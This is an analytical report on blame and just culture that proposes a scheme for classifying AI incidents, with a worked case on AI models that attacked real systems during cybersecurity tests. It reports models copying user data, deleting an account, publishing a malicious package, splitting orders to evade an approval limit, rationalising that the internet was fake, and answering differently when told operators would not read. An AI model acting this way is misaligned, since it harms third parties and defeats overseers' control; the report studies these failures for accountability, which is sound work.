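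Dekker supports this by going through the questions in Reason's tree. Managers ask whether a procedure was workable, but the people who wrote it and the people who use it may disagree. Workers also adapt written procedures constantly, because no procedure fits every situation, and a manager who calls an adaptation a "violation" has already sided with the rule. Training that one investigator considers deficient may be better than the industry standard. Legal definitions of negligence do not help much either, since somebody has to interpret words like "reasonable" and "prudent". Dekker also criticises Marx's categories of human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. In *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, a chapter of his book on the subject, he calls sorting people's behaviour by their supposed intentions "only apparently simple".

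Dekker's main example is a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker points out that one could equally describe the deaths as a failure to check the skills of surgeons arriving from abroad, or as a failure of the hospital, where, according to the surgeon's testimony, he had only medical students to help him operate. Each description suggests a different remedy, and a conviction would have provided only one of them.

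Dekker still thinks people should be accountable, but he distinguishes backward-looking accountability, which means finding and punishing the culprit, from forward-looking accountability, which means deciding what to change and who must change it. He would abolish penalties such as suspension after an incident, have a safety department respond first instead of the person's own manager, and involve the person in putting things right. He later developed this into a restorative just culture, which he contrasts with the retributive kind in *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*. People in a restorative culture start by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. A nurse who gave the wrong drug might have to tell the family what happened and help redesign the drug cupboard, and the hospital would have obligations to the family and to her.

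Those who defend a line between blameless and culpable acts reply that people will not trust a system without one. Reason argues in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that front-line workers know who the habitual rule-benders are, and that morale suffers when they see them get away with it. Those workers are also the people a reckless colleague is most likely to injure. Marx, whom Reason quotes, worried that aviation had so many amnesty schemes that an employee "needs to be a lawyer" to know whether it was safe to come forward. He proposed a structured method that an airline's disciplinary board could apply in the same way to everyone, and several US airlines adopted it with the backing of the machinists' union. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made the case from the public's side in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They accepted that most errors call for better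 systems, but argued that doctors who persistently ignore a proven safety rule, such as hand hygiene, should face penalties. They warned that if doctors answered every failure with "no blame", regulators and legislators would conclude that the profession was protecting its own.

Dekker's account fits much of the evidence, especially the wide gap between the public and safety experts, but not all of it. Participants in the Spanish study recognised the clearest recklessness more often than anything else, which would be odd if the categories depended entirely on who was judging. Baron and Hershey's students broke a standard they themselves accepted, so one can call their judgements mistaken without assuming that culpability is a fact about the act.

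His alternative also answers part of Reason's objection. A hospital can stop an unsafe surgeon from operating without first deciding how much the surgeon deserves to suffer. The alternative offers less to colleagues who want deliberate misconduct punished. But it is uncertain whether a clear line earns their trust, since Cooper (2023), in *Just cultures*, searched academic databases for evidence that just culture increases reporting or reduces incidents and found none. Reason and Dekker are closer on procedure. Reason wanted a "jury" of peers to decide hard cases, and Dekker also wants peers involved, so in both approaches someone has to choose the people who reach the verdict.

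### Safeguards for raters

Hiding the outcome from judges is the most direct remedy for outcome bias, and it is practical. In *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery with perinatal death*, a Norwegian study, two obstetricians from outside the research group judged the management of each delivery from a detailed summary that left out the newborn's condition. The same could work for incident reports if one person recorded the harm and another judged the conduct from a version without it. But whoever prepares that version knows the outcome and may select facts that point towards it, so the summary should also include warnings that turned out to mean nothing. Blinding may not remove the bias completely, and Lea and colleagues recommend that researchers test it.

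Having a second rater classify the same incident shows how much the label depends on who chose it. The two should work independently and compare answers only afterwards, because discussion can pressure one into agreeing with the other. Forster and colleagues calculated that all three reviewers on a panel of three must agree for 95 per cent confidence that medical care caused an outcome, and that two are never enough. The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, so it does not account for a bias they share. A database without enough raters to assign three to every incident could have two rate a random sample, publish the kappa for each class and send disagreements to a third.

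Raters also need a way to say they cannot decide. Participants in the Spanish study left 314 of 2,976 classifications blank and gave mixed answers to another 39, although the form offered only three categories. For three behaviours in a scene about a medical consultation, around half of the answers from primary care staff were unusable. If a form forces raters to choose in such cases, they will guess, and the resulting statistics will not show that they were unsure.

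A panel that includes peers can judge better than managers alone whether a rule was workable and what a competent colleague would have done. It may not be more lenient, since operational staff in Cromie's study were harsher than managers. The panel also needs members with no stake in the result. Dekker warns that a regulator that helps prosecute an individual may be tempted to play down its own part in the accident, and a company that classifies its own incidents has the same conflict of interest.

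Written reasons let other people check how the panel reached its verdict. In its advice on *traps for investigators*, New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority treats phrases such as "the pilot should have" as a sign that the investigator is judging from hindsight. The Joint Commission's *Mitigating Biases During Patient Safety Investigations* (2022), written for US hospitals, also warns of the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain an event by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. Raters can still use "should have" in a finding of negligence, which has to state what reasonable care required. But a rater who writes that an engineer should have checked the network settings ought to add what the engineer could see at the time that would have prompted the check.

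## Sorting AI incidents into negligence, model-driven deviation and unforeseeable error

A rater who writes that somebody should have checked the network settings also has to say who. In a hospital, it is usually a nurse or a doctor. After an AI incident, it may be the engineer who wrote the settings, her lab, an outside firm that ran a test, a company that deployed the model, or a user. The model's own behaviour may also need explaining. The AI Incident Database has fields for two kinds of responsible party: developers, who produced all or part of the system, and deployers, who are responsible for it once it is in use (definitions quoted in *From Incidents to Insights*).

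Raters could sort what these parties and the model did into developer negligence, model-driven deviation and unforeseeable error. The three classes and their tests are a new proposal, though many of the parts come from legal scholars, philosophers and safety researchers. Nobody has tried the whole scheme on a large set of incidents.

### Whose conduct to judge

Reason's tree still suits individual employees. If an engineer switched off a safeguard, the questions of whether she meant to and whether she knew the rule have definite answers, so her employer can take her through the tree if it has grounds to. The tree suits a company less well, because a company's knowledge may be scattered across several teams and it can act recklessly without any one person intending to. For a model, the question about drink and drugs is meaningless, and the question about intention has no agreed answer.

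Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law can assign liability without deciding whether an AI program has intentions. They compare AI programs to agents who act for other people and create risks but have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by giving a program the work that an employee used to do. They would therefore presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, train and use it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Courts sometimes ask what a person actually meant, because a stricter rule might deter people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that this concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened. A stricter rule could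 still deter developers, but negligence law is meant to deter them from taking unreasonable risks.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, go further towards treating a model's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should call such conduct intentional for a particular purpose, without making the model a legal person. A rater does not have to choose between these views, because she can compare what the model did with what it was allowed to do without deciding whether it acted intentionally.

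An older worry is that nobody may be responsible at all. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they control it. Normally the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification, and the operator if it works as specified. This division doesn't work well for machines that keep learning while in use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The operator didn't command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias thinks it unjust to fill this gap by blaming people who lacked control.

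Matthias's argument works better for a single event than for a type of event. The manufacturer could not know that the lift would strand this man on this day, but it did know that learning lifts sometimes strand people. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning. He rejects the reply that a manufacturer can predict errors statistically, because a statistic is no guarantee against error. But reasonable care does not require a guarantee. A developer who knows that an agent oversteps its limits in one run out of a thousand can restrict what the agent can reach. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from negligence law, arguing that a model's known tendency to behave erratically does not excuse later harm.

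In practice, somebody usually gets the blame for an accident, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how it tends to fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators shut off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as one, and its self-driving mode disabled the automatic brakes that Volvo had fitted. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at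 fault, and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Applied carelessly, Matthias's argument would clear everyone, while blaming only the person nearest the incident would make that person a crumple zone. A rater can avoid both errors by asking what each party could have changed before the incident, and what it knew or should have found out. The Uber driver could have watched the road more closely, but only Uber could have kept automatic emergency braking enabled.

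### Developer negligence

Developer negligence includes negligence by anyone acting for the developer, such as a firm hired to run its tests. If a deployer or user was careless, the rater can record negligence against that party instead. In each case, she has to establish what care was due, by whose standard, and whether the party failed to take it. Her evidence is the party's procedures and contracts, published standards, and dated records of the checks people made or skipped.

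For language models, Ayres and Balkin list duties to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as new problems appear. They add that a warning to users does not excuse a careless design. When different companies train a model, adapt it and sell access to it, each company's duty depends on its role. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that courts will hold developers to a higher standard than everyday users, because developers are experts.

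How much care is enough depends on the risk. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an engineer needs two hours, costing $300, to confirm that an agent's test account cannot send real payments. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that it can, and the average loss would then be $500,000, the expected loss is $2,500 and skipping the check is negligent. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50 and skipping it is reasonable. Scholars dispute the formula, and P is usually a guess. It must also be a guess from before the incident, since hindsight bias makes a rater who knows the result set it too high.

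Raters can supplement this calculation with a version of the substitution test. For a developer, the proposed question is whether a lab with similar resources and knowledge *would* have taken the precaution. Reason's wording, whether a colleague *could* have made the same error, suits a momentary slip. It is too lenient for a company, because a company has time to write checklists and appoint second reviewers, and almost any omission *could* occur at some other lab. The test is still difficult to apply because few labs are comparable and outsiders see only part of what they do.

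A more serious objection is that, under the test, no one is negligent if the whole industry shares a bad practice. The usual answer comes from *The T. J. Hooper*, a shipping case decided by Hand (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York met a gale off the New Jersey coast, and two of the barges sank. Four other tows had sheltered behind a breakwater that day, and those of their masters who testified had received a radio forecast or its equivalent. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were the crews' private sets, which did not work. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, so these owners had done nothing unusual.

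Hand found against the tugs all the same. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A good radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. He added that some precautions are so vital that omitting them is inexcusable even if the whole industry does it. He did not need that principle here, because one company did equip its tugs with radios. There was therefore no settled custom, and he could hold that this company was right and the others were "too slack". The case therefore firmly supports blaming a lab that omits a precaution at least one rival takes, but gives weaker support if no lab takes it.

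*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies the same case to AI labs. Citing guidance from the US standards agency NIST, it treats thorough testing records and a plan for halting the development of unacceptably risky systems as the accepted standard. Since many labs did not appear to have such plans, it concludes that many are probably already breaching a duty of care. That goes further than the tugboat case, because a radio cost little and halting development could cost a lab a great deal. Treating compliance as a complete defence is the opposite mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers could cite industry standards to show that they were not reckless, but after Hand's decision, meeting such standards is only evidence of care.

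The proposed test therefore has a second part. If comparable labs would not have taken the precaution either, the rater asks whether, before the incident, it was known, available and not burdensome relative to the risk. A yes to either part counts against the developer.

### Model-driven deviation

To decide whether a model deviated, a rater needs the instructions and permissions in force at the time, anything the developer had already said about how the model should behave, and a full record of what the model received and did. Without that record, the rater has only the company's account of what its model did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators.

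No developer intends its model to make mistakes, so if every mistake counted as a departure from the developer's intent, almost every incident would be classed as model-driven deviation. A narrower rule would count an act as a deviation only if it breached an instruction, a limit or a statement of intended behaviour that existed before the incident. A self-driving Cruise car's behaviour in October 2023 would not count as a deviation under this rule. The car pulled over after a collision without recognising that a pedestrian was pinned beneath it. According to Mukherjee and Chang, its software had misclassified the collision and then carried out a programmed safety routine. The result was terrible, but the designers had programmed the car to pull over, so a rater would look for the failure in the design and testing.

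The classification also depends on what the model had been told. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in 2026, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. When a model is given false information, the rater can ask whether its act would have been acceptable had the information been true. If so, the person who supplied the information contributed a separate failure. The act can still be a deviation if the model encountered evidence that the information was false and the developer had intended it to stop in that situation.

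For a model, the proposed substitution test is an experiment. The developer restores the situation as it was just before the act, then runs both the same model and other models from that point many times. The developer can also change one fact, such as a sentence in the instructions, to see whether the behaviour changes.

| Same model, re-run | Other models | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
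| Usually acts alike | Usually act alike | The situation invites the act, or the developers share a training practice that encourages it |
| Usually acts alike | Rarely act alike | Something in this model's training makes the act likely |
| Rarely acts alike | Rarely act alike | The act is uncommon, though it may still recur in heavy use |
| Rarely acts alike | Usually act alike | The re-run may have missed something about the original situation, or this model usually resists a common failure |

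None of these results is grounds for excusing the model or its developer. Managers stop blaming a nurse when her peers would have made the same error, because she could not reasonably have done better. But if five models all get round a spending limit in the same way, all five developers may have trained them badly, just as most tug owners had failed to supply radios. The experiment also doesn't show what the model intended or which part of its training caused the behaviour. The copy may be imperfect too, since websites change and a model might detect that it is being tested.

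A failure to reproduce the act proves little. If a model does something in 1 run out of 100, 50 re-runs have a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. Yet a company that runs the same task 10,000 times should expect it about 100 times. The developer should therefore publish the number of re-runs with the result.

### Unforeseeable error

Before calling an error unforeseeable, a rater looks for an earlier sign of the same problem that a careful developer would have noticed. If she finds none, she has to record where she looked. The obvious places to look are the developer's test results, earlier incidents, messages from worried staff and published research, and every item needs a date.

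Warning signs often exist before an accident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind disasters commonly seen as freak accidents, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but organisations failed to act on them. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals that doomed *Challenger* could fail. A rater should therefore judge a company by what all its staff knew between them, not only by what the person in charge knew. US courts have taken a similar approach. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1987 case, *United States v. Bank of New England*, in which the court added together what different employees knew and treated the total as the bank's own knowledge.

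They apply this reasoning to the records that AI systems produce. If a developer's logs or risk scores had flagged a type of failure, the developer can hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. On its own, this rule would reward developers who test less. They also cite a partial remedy from product liability law, which treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so an untested hazard can be as foreseeable as one that appears in a test report.

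Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer should answer for risks described in the model's training data, although they leave courts to decide how far that responsibility extends. Taken literally, this standard would leave the class of unforeseeable errors empty, because developers train large models on much of the public internet, where somebody has described almost every imaginable hazard. No engineer has read all of that material.

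The classification also depends heavily on how the rater describes the failure. Any failure is foreseeable if she describes it as broadly as "the model might misbehave", and unforeseeable if she is as specific as "the model would email this clerk on Tuesday". She could instead use the level of detail at which a developer chooses precautions, such as "the agent might email people outside the company". Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that US health organisations used to pick out patients for extra care. Its developers worried about racial bias, but they used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill the patient was. Because of existing inequalities, Black patients spend less than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers did not foresee this problem, but a careful developer could have checked whether costs reflect illness equally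 in all groups, so "unforeseeable" is hard to defend.

The class of unforeseeable errors should also shrink over time. Once a lab has published an account of a failure, other developers who could reasonably be expected to read it can no longer call the same kind of failure unforeseeable.

### Where the classes overlap and what they miss

A deviation is something the model did, while negligence and unforeseeable error concern what people could have done about it, so one incident can easily involve a deviation and one of the other two. Ayres and Balkin point out that the law already holds people liable for failing to train or supervise their agents with care, and would extend this to people who use a badly trained AI program. A rater who has found a deviation still has to ask why the model was capable of it and why it had the access it needed.

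The three classes also leave out foreseeable errors that occur despite reasonable care. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would sometimes report one in a healthy patient. Such a false alarm is foreseeable, but if the designers made a sensible choice and the system worked as intended, the error is neither negligence nor a deviation. Raters given only the three classes would have to choose a wrong one, so the form also needs a label such as "known risk, reasonable care taken", and "undetermined" for cases where the evidence is missing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unsolved whether any set of incident categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be detailed enough to be useful.

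### One label or several

In a hypothetical case, a bakery chain orders its ingredients through an AI agent. A lab trained the model, and a software vendor built the ordering service around it. The agent may order up to 500 kilograms of flour without a manager's approval, and it normally orders 450 a week. One night it decides that the chain needs 1,800 kilograms and places four orders of 450. The storeroom is full, so most of the flour is left in the yard, where it gets wet and has to be thrown away.

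| Contributing factor | Party that could have changed it | Label after three days | Label after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent split one large order into four and so avoided the approval limit | Lab and vendor | Model-driven deviation | Model-driven deviation |
| The lab released the model without fixing or disclosing this habit, which its own tests had shown | Lab | Undetermined, test results requested | Developer negligence |
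| The supplier's website began to show monthly needs where it had shown weekly ones | Vendor | Unforeseeable error | Vendor negligence, because the supplier had emailed a warning |

If the reviewers had to choose one label after three days, they would probably choose model-driven deviation. That label would be accurate, and the lab might retrain the model, but nobody would ask why the lab had ignored its own tests or why the vendor had not read its email. When the reviewers label each factor separately, they find three things to fix, and new evidence about one factor changes only that factor's label.

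Safety researchers have long objected to attributing accidents to a single cause. Kroll and colleagues describe accidents as combinations of contributing factors that may have no single root cause. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that investigators who trace a chain of events back to a root cause tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's error. Judges also divide responsibility. In the tugboat case, Hand found both that the barges' pumps had failed and that the tugs lacked radios, and the trial judge had held each tug and barge jointly liable to the coal's owners.

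The closest proposal is Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency graph", a diagram of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another. They use a system's goals as evidence of its makers' intent, its predictions as evidence of what the makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of the makers' care. They then trace culpability through the diagram to the people involved. But their method is for courts that must apportion liability, and it would be a lot of work for a database that handles hundreds of incidents.

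Labelling each factor also has drawbacks. It requires more judgements, and raters will disagree about some of them. A company could also list a dozen trivial factors to make its own negligence look small. To prevent this, raters can leave out factors that made the incident neither more likely nor more severe, and database operators can count incidents with at least one finding of negligence instead of comparing numbers of factors.

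Finally, raters can miss a failure that no single component caused. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. In that case, the rater can record how the components fit together as a factor and assign it to whoever had the authority to change it.

### How reports shift blame

A company that classifies its own incidents will be tempted to choose the label that damages it least. Blaming the model is the easiest choice, since the model cannot contest the finding or be penalized for it. Such a report is almost entirely about what the model "unexpectedly" did, and retraining is the only remedy it lists. It omits who gave the model access, what earlier tests had shown and who was monitoring it. A finding of deviation should therefore always come with a finding about the people who trained, tested and supervised the model, even if that finding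 is that they took reasonable care.

A report that blames a junior employee describes her actions minute by minute but omits what her screen showed, how much training she had had and who set her deadline. The remedy is often a reminder to staff. The order of the facts can also be a sign of unfair blame. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, ice had blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. Elish found that American news coverage of the official report led with the pilots' confusion. One typical story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about icing in these sensors and had begun to replace them. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry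 had already traced it to the manufacturer. Her comparison suggests that an operator is most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when a label is also most likely to be wrong.

A report that blames a vendor may be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment. That explains how the models reached the internet, but a rater also needs to know who specified the environment, who accepted it and who was supposed to check it. If a report omits these details, the vendor may be blamed for failures that were partly its customer's.

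Companies can shift blame onto users in the same way. After a driver died in 2016 using Tesla's Autopilot, the company said that neither he nor the software had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay attentive. Dobbe recounts that US investigators acknowledged the driver's error but also found that the design had let him stop paying attention for long periods and could not identify a truck crossing his path. A developer may likewise argue that a user who tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards broke the chain of causation. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user tricked the model, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient, and a rater can ask for the same proof.

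### A procedure for raters

The following procedure is also a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a taxonomy of technical failures whose users mark each label "known" or "potential". It also describes a European Commission reporting template in which reporters give a likely cause at first and a root cause later.

1. Write down what happened in order, without causes or blame. Save the activity log, the instructions, the permissions, the model version and earlier test results, and note anything that is missing.
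2. Record the harm separately, so that raters can judge the conduct without knowing how badly things turned out.
3. List the contributing factors. Keep a factor only if the incident would have been less likely or less severe without it, and look beyond the last person or model to act.
4. For each factor, name every party that could have changed it. Use roles, such as "lab" or "outside evaluator", and leave the conduct of individual employees to their employer's own process.
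5. If a factor is the model's behaviour, compare it with the instructions, the limits and the developer's earlier statements, taking account of what the model had been told. Label a breach "model-driven deviation". Re-run the model if possible, and report how many times. Then add a factor for the training, access or supervision that made the breach possible.
6. For every other factor, search for dated signs that somebody knew of this type of failure, or that reasonable testing would have revealed it. If there are none, label the factor "unforeseeable error" and list where you looked.
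7. If the failure was foreseeable, ask whether a comparable party would have taken a precaution against it. If not, ask whether one was nevertheless known, available and cheap in relation to the risk. If the party omitted such a precaution, label the factor "negligence" and name the party. Otherwise write "known risk, reasonable care taken".
8. If the evidence does not settle a question, write "undetermined" and state what evidence would settle it.
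9. Have a second rater label the factors independently. Publish the labels as provisional, mark each one "known" or "potential", give the reasons, and set a date for review.
10. When a label changes, keep the old one visible. Record the date, the new evidence, who made the change and who asked for it.

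## A worked case: Anthropic's reclassified cybersecurity incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic published three accounts of its models breaking into real organisations' systems, and its verdict changed each time. The incidents are a good test of the procedure because Anthropic released unusually detailed evidence of what the models did. Its first verdict also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which is often a rater's only evidence of why a model acted.

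### What happened

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises in this case. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking and told them they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed let the models reach the internet.

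On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in six runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. In total, Anthropic found four incidents in seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

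| Model | Problem with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | Entered the real company's systems and copied user data; in one run, also deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
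| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise pointed towards a public software repository | Published a malicious package there, which 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

### Three verdicts in six weeks

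In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. It was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

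The company said it was following the custom of the blameless postmortem, a written review common in software companies that explains a failure without assigning fault to individuals, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Avoiding blame makes sense for the engineers at both companies, who have to be frank about who configured what. But a model does not need the same reassurance, and the July post already contained reasons to examine the models' conduct more closely. Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was in a real company's system and carried on. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake.

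The belief-based explanation spread quickly. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". That was Anthropic's inference from the model's own words, but readers would take it as fact. Early inferences like this can easily end up in incident databases, which rely on such articles.

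On 31 August, Anthropic named a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. It had not yet established whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet. The next day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

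On 9 September, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It still considered the configuration error the proximate cause, but said the error had also exposed a failure in the models. It admitted that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said. In July, it had singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that kept attacking after learning that its target was probably real, but in September it was most worried about Mythos 5, which had mostly written that everything was simulated.

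Someone who reads only the July post could still record the incidents as a purely operational failure. The post has a correction dated 3 August about the name of a test, but no notice that the verdict has changed.

### What changed the verdict

Anthropic began by reading the models' chain of thought more closely. A model writes this reasoning before it acts, and it may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. It clearly described the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 per cent. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and ignored the question in 27 per cent. It never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet or in a simulation.

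The investigators then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5 that had not taken part in the attack, and these judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. The original model would have recognised only 28 per cent as real, even if it had silently done so every time it ignored the question of whether the evidence was real. The gap was smaller for the internal research model. While deliberating about whether the internet was real, it read 31 per cent of the evidence as suggesting that it was, compared with 66 per cent for a fresh instance.

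This comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it does not fully isolate the model's bias. The fresh instances saw each item without the earlier context, which had included Anthropic's false statement about internet access, so some of the gap may come from Anthropic's mistake.

The investigators learned more about what drove the behaviour by resampling, which means re-running a model from a recorded point, often with altered evidence. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made it less likely to attack. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it kept acting outside the practice network in about 45 per cent of re-runs, with or without the stronger signs.

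When the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Belief therefore made some difference, but the model apparently stopped only when given something close to proof. When a person recognises a serious risk and carries on anyway, that is close to what Marx calls reckless behaviour. Anthropic uses "recklessness" more broadly, for a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

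Telling Opus 4.7 that access was not permitted changed its behaviour more than showing it that the company was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unaltered re-runs, and in about 67 per cent after the investigators added a record showing that the company was genuine and had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read, without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

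Anthropic was encouraged in July that the internal research model had stopped, but resampling made this much less reassuring. When the investigators re-ran the model from the point where it identified the company as real, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. It might have stopped later in the other cases, but the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic had relied partly on that single run when it tentatively suggested in July that newer models behave better.

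Finally, the investigators used interpretability, a set of methods for studying a model's internal activity. One tool turns this activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19 per cent) the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but it may only have been summarising the text, because the model was writing out an argument that the world was simulated.

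None of these methods directly shows what a model believes. Re-runs start partway through an episode, so a model may continue a harmful course already under way. Another model also has to invent the outside systems' responses. Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But those answers also depended on the supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

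The company also built a simulated version of the exercise to see how other models would behave. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Five older or smaller models ranged from 12 to 39 per cent. These figures do not estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them. The models also sometimes concluded, correctly, that the simulation was fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others is more informative than the rates, although Anthropic is cautious about using this test to rank its models precisely.

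### Labelling each factor

The labels below apply the three classes to Anthropic's published evidence. They are provisional, and "developer negligence" here is not a legal finding.

| Contributing factor | Party that could have changed it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked that the exercises were cut off from the internet | Anthropic and Irregular | Developer negligence |
| The prompts set no limits on where to search and wrongly ruled out internet access | Anthropic | Developer negligence |
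| There was no working second layer of defence | Anthropic and Irregular | Developer negligence, less certain |
| The fictional company shared its name with a real one | Irregular | Developer negligence |
| The command for giving up did not work | Anthropic | Undetermined |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model attacked real systems | Anthropic | Model-driven deviation |
| The early Opus 4.6 attacked a real system | Anthropic | Undetermined |
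| Anthropic left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training | Anthropic | Undetermined |
| Tests before release did not reveal how far the models would go | Anthropic | Undetermined |

The unverified network access is the clearest case. Anthropic had intended the exercises to have no internet connection, so it had already accepted the need for the precaution and only had to check that it was in place. Testing whether each machine can reach the internet takes little effort, and checking an environment once protects every run in it. That makes the check worthwhile even though the incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Nobody outside the industry knows how many other labs ran such checks, but the precaution was known, available and easy, which is enough for a finding of negligence.

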